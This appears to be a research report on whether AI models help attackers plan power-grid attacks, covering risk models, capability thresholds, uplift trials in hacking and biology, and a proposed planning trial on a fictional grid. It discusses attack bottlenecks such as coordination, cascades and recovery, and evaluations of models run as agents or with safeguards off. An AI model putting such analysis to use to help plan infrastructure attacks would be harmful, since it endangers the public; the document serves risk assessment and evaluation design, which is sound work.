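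When the inspector general reported in January 2015, former officials and outsiders apparently faced no penalty for disclosing such information. Congress passed a new law that December, under which FERC (2016) set criteria for designating CEII, prohibited unauthorised disclosure, and established sanctions for its employees and certain others who knowingly break the rules. The Department of Energy's *Critical Electric Infrastructure Information; New Administrative Procedures* (2020) explains how the energy secretary can designate such information independently. The government has also withdrawn some ordinary maps. The Department of Homeland Security announced that its open portal of infrastructure data would close in August 2025, according to Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data*.

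### Does a model only repeat what is public?

People who doubt that language models help attackers often argue that the models can only repeat the public text they learned from. If that is true, most of the models' answers about the grid would fail RAND's test of uniqueness. For example, a model may give the location of a power plant, but an attacker can already find that on a road map.

The opposing argument is that public information helps an attacker only once someone has found and understood it. The relevant material is scattered across long documents in several languages, written for engineers. A model can search, combine, translate and explain it, then answer follow-up questions. In January 2026, Volksstimme reported a warning from BDEW, the German association of energy and water utilities, that AI-based search could systematically collect published grid data and prepare it for use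 in attacks. BDEW has an interest in the claim because it wants lighter disclosure duties for its members, and it was describing a possibility, not a known case. But RAND's study can't refute the claim, because RAND did not examine the combining of sources.

RAND's findings even give the second argument some support. Its researchers named human expertise as one of the things attackers need for detailed planning. An experienced engineer can tell someone that they have misunderstood a textbook, and a model often can too. For a group with no engineers of its own, that feedback is probably more useful than any document the model could retrieve.

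The claim that everything is already on the internet is a good reason to doubt that models help attackers find information, but a weak reason to doubt that they help attackers understand it. Combining sources can still lead to wrong conclusions, however. Wang and Rong were trained researchers working with real data, and their main prediction failed a more realistic test. A model that combined the same sources could reach a similar conclusion much faster and state it with too much confidence.

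Public sources and language models both lack certain information, such as the current configuration of a particular site. Lawfare's *How Likely Is A Successful Attack On The Electric Grid?* points out that malware able to stop one power plant would not work at another, so a wide attack might need dozens of versions. The article also raises concern about a West Point study suggesting that attackers could set off cascading failures in ways people had not understood. A cascade would spare attackers much of the work at individual sites, but they would first have to predict it.

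Attackers also have to get access, through an intrusion, an insider or a site visit. They need practice, because a team that has read about an operation may still fail at it under pressure. Feedback is perhaps the hardest to replace, because someone with a wrong plan may discover the mistake only by trying it, and a failed attempt can alert the utility. A model can criticise the plan beforehand, but if it has only public sources and the attacker's description, it lacks the same facts as the attacker.

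### Why information adds less to simple sabotage

A saboteur who wants one local outage needs little of this. Manuel Atug of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the newspaper taz that anyone can see where power lines and power stations are "on every map and on a walk" (taz's *Das neue Kritis-Dachgesetz*). He was criticising a German law on critical infrastructure that parliament passed in January 2026, weeks after the Berlin arson attack. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Schutz für die kritische Infrastruktur* reports that the governing parties had added a request that the government review published information about infrastructure and remove it where possible. Atug expects secrecy to cause accidents because builders will dig into cables they weren't told about.

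Accounts conflict on whether public data helped the Berlin attackers, who cut off power to about 45,000 households, most of them for several days. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the city's energy senator, Franziska Giffey, said the attackers had probably used public data to choose the location, while the group that claimed responsibility said the cables were "not publicly documented". Neither account involves a language model. The headline mentions AI because the group objects to the energy that AI uses.

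Suppose a saboteur already has a 95% chance of learning enough to cause a local outage. Perfect information would multiply the chance of success by at most 1.05, compared with 3.3 for the hypothetical attacker in the four-stage example. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is probably real. Most people who could attack a substation are unwilling to do it or afraid of arrest, and a better description of the equipment wouldn't change that.

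Information could still affect how much damage a saboteur does if it identified a choke point, where the grid has few alternative routes. RAND made an exception for choke points, but finding one takes network analysis, for which public maps are a poor guide.

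## Risk models of a large grid attack

A larger outage takes more planning, so a language model might contribute more to it. Nobody has yet blacked out a large part of a country by hacking, so researchers study the possibility with risk models, which break a hypothetical attack into its requirements and estimate how hard each would be to meet. Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), from the AI governance non-profit GovAI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. Van der Merwe concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards and that a $10 billion attack may be a better one.

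### The $100 billion scenario

GovAI estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. It puts this at four orders of magnitude (about 10,000 times) more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The earlier estimate for the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which assumed a six-hour outage for all 225,000 customers, allows a rough check:

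- scenario: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours
- Ukraine: 1.35 million customer-hours
- ratio: about 12,400

A customer here is an electricity account, which may serve a whole household. If the average account served 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. If the outage lasted three hours and each account served one person, it would rise to about 25,000. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* puts the number affected at 250,000 people, which gives a ratio of about 11,200. The ratio is therefore about four orders of magnitude under any reasonable assumptions.

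That doesn't make the attack 10,000 times as hard, because a cascading failure spreads without further effort from the attacker. The accidental 2003 North American blackout affected roughly 50 million people. If they lost power for a day on average, the total was 1.2 billion person-hours, almost 900 times the Ukrainian outage. An outage can therefore grow this large without an attacker if the grid is in a bad enough state. On this estimate, the scenario is still 14 times as large as the 2003 blackout, mainly because the power has to stay off for a week.

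The dollar figure, which works out at $143 per person per day, also looks about right. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* cites an estimate by the security firm Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group that an attack affecting 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day. At 2.5 people per customer, that is $156 per person per day, or $109 billion for the whole scenario. The match is partly luck, because daily costs could rise during a long outage as hospitals and waterworks run out of backup fuel, while some factories would make up lost production afterwards.

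### Earlier scenarios and what has dated

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a similar scenario. Hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., and the economy loses between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. The number of people is close to GovAI's, but the losses are at least twice as high, largely because the report counts indirect damage to the economy over five years. In the middle version, only $130 billion of the $544 billion total is direct loss.

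Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's considered the attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely, and gave it a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, which would be a 0.5% chance each year if read as a forecast. The number probably reflects insurance practice more than knowledge of hackers, because insurers commonly use a 1-in-200-year loss to decide how much capital to hold.

The weak point of the Lloyd's scenario is the length of the blackout. The attackers damage about fifty generators, roughly 10% of the region's capacity, and the whole grid fails. Restoring half the supply takes three days, and restoring 90% takes three weeks. The objection, made in a preliminary 2024 threat model from a two-week research sprint, is that the other 90% of capacity would still be intact and operators could probably restart most of it within a day. By the threat model's estimate, attackers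 would have to damage around 400 generators to keep half the supply off for more than a day.

Lloyd's partly answered this by suggesting that utilities might refuse to reconnect their plants until they understood what had caused the damage. The American company Colonial Pipeline was similarly cautious in 2021, when it stopped delivering fuel for six days after ransomware hit only its office systems, because it wasn't sure how far the intruders had got. Three weeks still seems too long for a mostly undamaged grid, since the pressure to restore power would be enormous.

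In the 2024 model, the chance of a successful attack is at most 1% a year, a figure described as a subjective guess. Lloyd's figure of 0.5% falls within that range, but this doesn't confirm either figure because both are weakly supported.

Lloyd's 2015 scenario, built around fifty large generators, is dated because the grid has changed. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that spreading generation, batteries and control systems across the country can greatly increase the number of targets an adversary must disrupt to cause a blackout. However, it also notes that start-ups and other companies outside the utilities now control the flow of power from many small sources. The number of organisations an attacker must target may therefore have grown much less since 2015 than the amount of equipment.

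The 2024 risk model's assessment of AI became outdated much faster. The assessment was that language models were still far from giving meaningful help with a grid attack, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 2.5% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Less than two years later, newer agents solved every challenge in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. The other reason, that language models lack the private details of particular grids, has held up better.

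### Coordination as the constraint

GovAI examines two ways an attacker could keep the power off for a week: damaging critical equipment that is slow to repair, or triggering a cascading blackout and then preventing people from restoring the grid. Restoring power after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal took at most 16 hours, so an attacker who relied on a cascade would have to block restoration for about ten times as long.

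Van der Merwe found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either pathway, so a model could not make the whole attack feasible by supplying one skill. He thinks attackers are limited by their operational capacity to coordinate many different capabilities across dozens to hundreds of targets. A team with an expert for every task could still be unable to do all the tasks at a hundred places in the same week.

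Even the small Ukrainian attack took some coordination. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* describes how the attackers cut the power, hindered the recovery and tied up a call centre so that customers couldn't report outages. Knake similarly wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that an attacker of the US grid would have to be an organisation able to recruit and coordinate its team.

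If this is right, it complicates the Frontier Model Forum's advice that developers should look for the bottlenecks in an attack and avoid helping with them. To show whether a model would make a coordinated attack possible, a test would have to cover a long operation with many parts, not just one technical skill.

The main obstacle is organisational, but that isn't very reassuring, because AI agents might make coordination easier. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of human labour has held back cyberattacks and that replacing people with AI could lead to far more of them. If each of 100 targets took a specialist six months, the operation would need 50 person-years of work, which a large state could staff but a criminal group usually couldn't. If agents did 90% of the work, five specialists could finish the rest in a year. A smaller team is also easier to recruit,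 pay and keep quiet.

Secrecy is harder to automate. If utilities have an independent 1% chance of noticing each of 100 intrusions before the attack begins, all 100 stay hidden 37% of the time. At 5%, this falls to 0.6%. One discovery can spoil much of the operation, because utilities warn one another. Agents might finish sooner, leaving defenders less time, but they could also generate more suspicious activity, and copies of the same model may repeat the same mistake at every site. Agents would still need private information about each site.

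Agents probably loosen the constraint without removing it, but it's unclear by how much. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but couldn't yet carry them out autonomously. Agents have improved quickly since then, so that judgement may already be out of date for simpler targets. A more informative test would be whether a group of agents can keep a long operation consistent and hidden across several defended networks at once.

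### Where to set the threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. These safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate users, so a threshold should correspond to a real increase in risk. GovAI argues against using the $100 billion grid attack as a threshold for costly safeguards aimed only at that scenario. It considers weak attackers and leading states separately.

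For weak attackers, the premise is that a model that could enable them to carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. This is plausible because the ability to coordinate so much varied work is very general. A computer worm, by comparison, copies itself from machine to machine, so its makers don't have to organise an operation at each target. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models how AI could help attackers develop data-damaging worms like NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to the US government. A weak group that could manage a hundred grid intrusions with AI could presumably have released a destructive worm earlier.

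*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. A model's help could therefore lead to harm sooner in cyber operations, even if the worst biological attack would do much more damage.

Even if other dangers arrive first, developers' response to them will protect the grid only if it comes in time and includes safeguards that also cover grid attacks. A filter that blocks worm-writing wouldn't necessarily stop a model from helping with electrical engineering or organising a large team's work.

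GovAI notes that top-tier states may already have the required capacity. Fear of retaliation or escalation seems to be what holds them back outside active conflict, so making the attack easier would have an unclear effect on the risk. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, made a similar point about deterrence in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), saying that the United States would respond, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace".

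The qualification "outside active conflict" matters because in a war, the cost of an attack may restrain states more than the fear of retaliation. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. The experts Axios spoke to tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. If cheaper operations led states to place more intruders in one another's grids, mistakes would have more opportunities to occur, even if no government wanted a blackout.

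Deterrence also seems weaker for smaller attacks. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, news emerged in August 2026 that Iranian hackers had broken into a British power plant and shut it down for four days in July. If states avoid only the attacks that would certainly bring retaliation, a $100 billion threshold selects the attacks they are least likely to carry out. This supports GovAI's preference for a lower threshold.

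Smaller states and well-funded criminal groups fall between the weak attackers and the leading states. A smaller state might have competent engineers but too few to work on a hundred targets, a shortage that AI agents could relieve. It would also have more to fear from retaliation than a great power. Criminals rarely profit from destroying the economy they live off. Probably few attackers have both this middling capacity and a wish to do $100 billion of damage, but their number matters more to the argument than the weakest and strongest attackers do.

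GovAI's last premise is that $10 billion attacks appear qualitatively easier. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million people without power for one day, or 10 million for a week. Knake put the cost of the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion. An attacker aiming at $10 billion could therefore succeed with one very large cascade and a normal recovery, whereas an attacker aiming at $100 billion would also have to disrupt the recovery.

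An attack at the lower threshold would still cause about 1,200 times the disruption of the 2015 attack in Ukraine, so it is easier only in comparison with an extraordinarily difficult one. The lower threshold also makes uplift from a model harder to demonstrate, because more states could already carry out such an attack without one.

The choice between the two thresholds should depend on expected harm. A $10 billion attack contributes more expected harm than a $100 billion attack if it is over ten times as likely. That seems very likely because the smaller attack is easier to carry out, though no one has the data to prove it.

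Damage estimates are imprecise. Batteries International reports that the security company Gridlock modelled a coordinated attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid and estimated the damage at $12 billion to $65 billion. For a major attack in Britain, where an outage could affect 67 million people, Gridlock estimated only £2 billion to £10 billion. Gridlock has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a neutral modeller would struggle to predict whether an attack would cause more or less than $10 billion in damage.

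A threshold must also specify whether it counts one event or a year's total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a participant's comment that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed a "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year worldwide. The participant does not break down the losses. Even if the claim is correct, they could come from thousands of frauds and extortions, which would not show that anyone can black out a city.

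### From test scores to estimates of risk

Developers can't tell from any of these scenarios how much a particular model changes the risk. Murray and colleagues try to link risk to a model's capability. They start with estimates for attackers who have no AI, then ask experts how those estimates would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Repeating the question for higher scores shows how risk might grow with capability. For the scenarios that people didn't assess, language models simulated the experts. This takes few resources, but simulated experts may agree with one another more than real ones would.

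One scenario from Murray and colleagues involves an attack on smaller infrastructure, typically a regional US electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers. The attacker wants to be able to cause billions of dollars in damage in a future international crisis, but not enough to guarantee retaliation. About a million customers lose power. At the Dragos and Brattle rate of $390 per customer per day, the outage would have to last more than five days to cost $2 billion, so the damage depends heavily on how quickly the utilities recover.

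An invented example shows how uncertainty builds up in a model of this type:

| Factor | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 5 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Damage per success | $3 billion | $1 billion to $9 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $30 million | $2 million to $460 million |

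The central result comes from multiplying the four central estimates. For the range, Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values and records the spread of results. There is a shortcut if the factors are independent and each is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low (a lognormal distribution). The ranges above extend by multiples of 2, 2, 10 and 3 on either side, and they combine as follows:

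10^√(0.30² + 0.30² + 1² + 0.48²) ≈ 15

Each term is the base-10 logarithm of one of the multiples. The chance of success accounts for about 70% of the sum under the root, so better data on the other factors would barely narrow the range of the estimate. The average is about $120 million, four times the central estimate, because a few very costly combinations of factors raise it.

Suppose experts believe that a new model doubles the chance of success, and that the true effect is almost certainly between no change and a quadrupling. The central estimate rises to $60 million, with a range from about $4 million to $1 billion, which overlaps almost completely with the range before the model arrived. The experts know the relative change to within a factor of two, but the absolute risk only to within a factor of about 17. A developer could reasonably act on the estimate of relative change, but a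 threshold in dollars has to rely on the estimate of absolute risk.

Hacking benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained technical tasks. If van der Merwe is right that coordination is the main obstacle to a large grid attack, a model could get perfect scores on these benchmarks without removing that obstacle. It could also get much better at managing long projects with little change in its scores.

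*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as an aid to setting thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, where the probability of each quantity depends on the ones that point to it. New evidence about one quantity changes the estimates for the others. An analyst could use such a network to include coordination explicitly.

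Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can coordinate a large operation. An attack has a 2% chance of success if it can and 0.5% if it can't, which gives 0.8% overall. The developer then runs a test that capable models pass 80% of the time and incapable ones 10% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

The attack's chance of success rises to 1.5%. But if models that can't coordinate also passed 30% of the time, perhaps by exploiting a loophole, the same pass would raise the probability that the model can coordinate to only 40%, and the attack's chance of success to only 1.1%.

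A network can also represent correlated factors, which the multiplication in the table can't. For example, a language model that made coordination easier would probably increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. But a network can require many judgements, since an outcome that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs up to 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies the network. For a grid attack, experts would have to estimate most of these, because no recorded cyberattack comes close to the size in question.

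## Experiments comparing people with and without a model

Experts who fill in a risk model can take at least one of their numbers from experiments, namely how much better people do at a task with a language model than without one. The published experiments cover hacking and biology, but none appears to have measured how much a model helps people plan an attack on a power grid. They can only suggest what such an experiment might find and how to run it.

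### RAND's trial of hacking tasks

The most relevant experiment is the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which AISI commissioned from RAND to learn how much models help people who are less skilled than expert hackers. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use models as chatbots, and the control groups worked without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on the harder challenges.

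Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete intrusion. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. These are all IT subjects, and RAND lists no task that involved OT. The results therefore apply mostly to gaining access to a network, and much less to choosing a target or understanding a substation.

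AI access generally did not raise the completion rate for full attack chains by a statistically significant amount at any skill level. On the easiest chain, it raised the rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI.

A trial of this size can only roughly estimate how much AI helps. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that completion rose from 30% to 48%. The 95% interval around that 18-point gain would run roughly from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, at 13 points plus or minus about 30. On the harder chains, almost nobody succeeded in either group, so the trial can't distinguish a useless model from one whose help falls just short of what the task requires.

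Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than equal help at every step. In a risk model, this would probably appear as more people making attempts. That matters for local sabotage or ordinary cybercrime, where many people might try, but much less for a large grid attack, where beginners would still fail at a later stage.

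Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures include only people who finished, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they were probably slow, so the figures could understate how much AI speeds up any given person.

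The results for the harder chains were soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models as agents on a user's computer. It solved all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. If novices can do the same, uplift on the hardest chains would now be close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody finished those chains in 2025.

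Sperisen and colleagues think anyone who can install the program could manage it. That is plausible for these particular challenges, but RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves and had no control group. A new trial would have to give agents to novices and measure how many can install the program, notice when the agent is stuck, and know what to ask for next.

### Competitions and company tests

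Hacking competitions involve far more people than trials do. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. The analysis covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams that worked without them. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference is about 18 to 36 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

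The teams weren't randomly assigned to work with or without agents. A team that can set up an agent and connect it to the competition may already have more skill or time than the average entrant. NeuroGrid therefore shows that teams with agents did better, but not how much of the difference was due to the agents.

Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5%. This is consistent with RAND's suggestion that novices gain more. Part of the drop may be a ceiling effect, since a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can raise its solve rate to at most 1.67 times its current level. The best human team still beat the best AI team, and every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a similar pattern in Hack The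 Box benchmarks, where AI-assisted teams worked faster but the top human team solved more.

Meta ran an earlier trial in 2024 as part of CyberSecEval 3, its collection of cybersecurity tests. Sixty-two employees, about half of them experts in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge without a model and then another with Llama 3, and Meta found no significant uplift. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have made it look more useful than it was. The result is now mostly of historical interest because models have improved greatly and people can hand a whole task to an agent, whereas Meta's volunteers could only ask for advice.

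*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes combining automated cyber tests with studies in which experts worked with the model. Experts can judge whether a model's help is useful, but such a study measures uplift only if comparable people do the same work without the model. In most of the cyber tests that AISI published in 2026, models worked alone. One that it released in December did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

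Models may also help defenders, though researchers have barely begun to test this with people. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) piloted an experiment in which people repair software flaws with and without a model. They suspect that a model speeds up the work but leads people to accept superficial repairs that pass ordinary checks without making the software secure. An attacker who relies on a model could similarly accept a plan that looks sound but would not work.

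### What two biology studies found

Biology researchers have run longer experiments than anyone in cybersecurity. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use search engines, textbooks, databases and videos, and could read forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked messaging so that participants couldn't ask an expert. The control group couldn't use AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

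All participants took a four-hour course in using models before being randomly assigned to work with or without one, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

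Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. At 21 of the 22 stages of the work they tracked, more of the participants with models also got that far than of those without.

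People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't convey. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and a suitable method before assembling anything. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, but only 29 used the right fragments with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

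Of those who started the hands-on work correctly, 41% finished it. If all 60 had started correctly, 25 would have succeeded at the same rate. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned carefully may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad planning seems to have been about as large an obstacle as lack of manual skill, at least in this task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

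The original scoring hid this problem. It counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, because many people had requested several fragments that included the right ones. Scoring of grid plans should avoid the same mistake, since a plan that names twenty possible targets will probably include a good one by luck.

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could switch between several models and compare their answers, as a real attacker might. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies.

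That is a large uplift, but the evidence for each task comes from only a fraction of the 57 participants. Ten worked on the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 worked on coding and longer problems, each usually on a single task. Most of the participants on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist without a model.

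Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible. On one test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without models. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices evidently ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

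The models gave no clear benefit on one set of problems, where participants scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed most of what a model could have added. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, which may also have affected the scores. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift on such problems comes from finding and selecting information. The measured uplift in a grid-planning trial could then be large or small depending on how many documents researchers give the control group.

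### From written tasks to physical ones

A novice can write a good protocol and still fail in the laboratory. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with a model as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That isn't evidence of uplift by itself, since a few people in the control group of Hong and colleagues' study succeeded without one.

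Some of the gap comes from knowledge that is easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants also had to judge by eye whether something had gone wrong. A model could help only if they noticed the problem and then described it or uploaded an image, and forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded one.

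Mistakes also set people back further in physical work. A wrong answer on a written test loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, but someone who chooses the wrong material in the first week of a laboratory project may spend the next month on work that can't succeed. An expert would catch many such errors in a model's advice, but a novice often can't tell good advice from bad. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

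How far the laboratory trial's results apply to a power grid depends on the kind of attack. Hacking doesn't require manual dexterity, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, so the trial may understate how much a good plan helps with an intrusion. Physical sabotage requires someone to go to a site and act there, but simple sabotage takes less skill than cell culture.

In both cases, attackers also have fewer chances to practise. A novice in a laboratory can fail and start again with fresh materials, but a failed attack may alert the utility.

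### A planning trial on a fictional grid

Researchers could measure uplift in planning without endangering a real grid. They would invent a country, its power companies and its network, without copying real ones, and give participants about as much information as the public has about a real grid. Participants would state a target and an intended effect, estimate the people, skills, money and time they would need, and list what they still had to find out. They would not write code or technical procedures. The researchers would vet the participants and keep the plans and the scoring guide confidential.

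*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift becomes a clearer concept once a study describes an actor with particular motives and resources. For a grid, a useful role would be a well-funded group with no power engineers, because that is where a model seems most likely to make a difference. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | Resources | What a comparison with the control group would show |
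|---|---|---|
| Control | Search engines, textbooks and ordinary software, with all AI blocked | |
| Hired help | The same, plus ten hours with a power engineer | How much expertise a group could buy |
| Model with safeguards | The same as the control group, plus a frontier model run as an agent | Uplift for an ordinary customer |
| Model without safeguards | The same agent with its safeguards switched off | Uplift if the safeguards fail |

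Someone planning a grid attack without a model can get help from other people as well as documents, but trials rarely include a group with hired help. Such a group could do better or worse than the group with a model. Transformer reports that AISI found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting biology experiments. Researchers should also collect plans from the model working alone, which takes little effort and would show whether participants were underusing it.

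*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people with access to a model often use it less than researchers expect, so all participants should practise beforehand, as they did in the laboratory trial. A pilot is just as important, because it can show whether the task is too hard. If nearly every plan fails, the trial will have the same problem as the RAND study and the study by Hong and colleagues.

Three experts, such as grid operators and protection engineers, would score each plan without knowing which group it came from. An editor would first have to put every plan into the same format, because the length and layout could still reveal the group after the names were removed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists.

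The experts would mark plans down for errors that would end the attempt, unrealistic budgets and long lists of alternative targets. A power-flow simulation of the fictional grid would separately check whether the chosen target could produce the intended effect, because a persuasive plan can still get the physics wrong. Participants should also state how confident they are. When the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. An attacker with a confident but mistaken plan may be less dangerous than its writing suggests.

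The sample size depends on the smallest gain worth detecting and on how well the experts agree. By the usual statistical standards:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (d² × r)

Here d is the gain in standard deviations of the plans' true quality, and r is the reliability of the scores, from 0 to 1. A gain of half a standard deviation would lift an average participant above about 69% of the control group. If two experts' scores for the same plans have a correlation of 0.5, one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and the trial needs 126 people per group to detect that gain. Averaging three experts' scores raises the reliability to 0.75 and reduces the number to 84.

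Comparing three groups with the control gives three chances of a false alarm. Correcting for this raises the required group size to about 112 people, or 448 in all, almost three times as many as in RAND's trial. If each expert spent an hour on each plan, the scoring would take 1,344 hours, about eight months of full-time work for one person. A smaller trial with only the control group and the unrestricted model would need 168 people, but it wouldn't show how the model compares with hired help.

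The trial could also have a second round, in which the researchers give participants some of the internal information that an intruder might find and ask them to revise their plans. This would cover the planning that attackers do after getting in, as they did in Poland.

Even with a second round, the trial would measure only planning, not gaining access, staying hidden or coordinating a large team over many months. Volunteers also face no risk of arrest and no defender who reacts to what they do. Using an invented grid also biases the results. A model can't draw on anything it has learned about a real network, which could make the measured uplift too small, while participants work from tidy documents that are less confusing than real ones.

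The result would also soon be out of date. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes standard task libraries and versioned test systems as emerging solutions to problems in such trials. With these, researchers could reuse the fictional grid and the scoring guide for each new model, though they would have to keep the material out of the models' training data.

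## Tests of models on industrial control systems

No one has yet run such a trial, so the nearest evidence comes from tests in which a model works mostly alone on industrial tasks. Some of these tests end with a written plan and others with a change in a physical process. They measure what the model can do rather than how much it helps an attacker, and hardly any of the testers measured what people could do without a model.

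### Attack plans from supplied information

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a study of how well ten models plan attacks on industrial systems, including water treatment and electricity distribution. Six were frontier models, two were American open-weight models and two were foreign open-weight models, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Frenos did not name the models.

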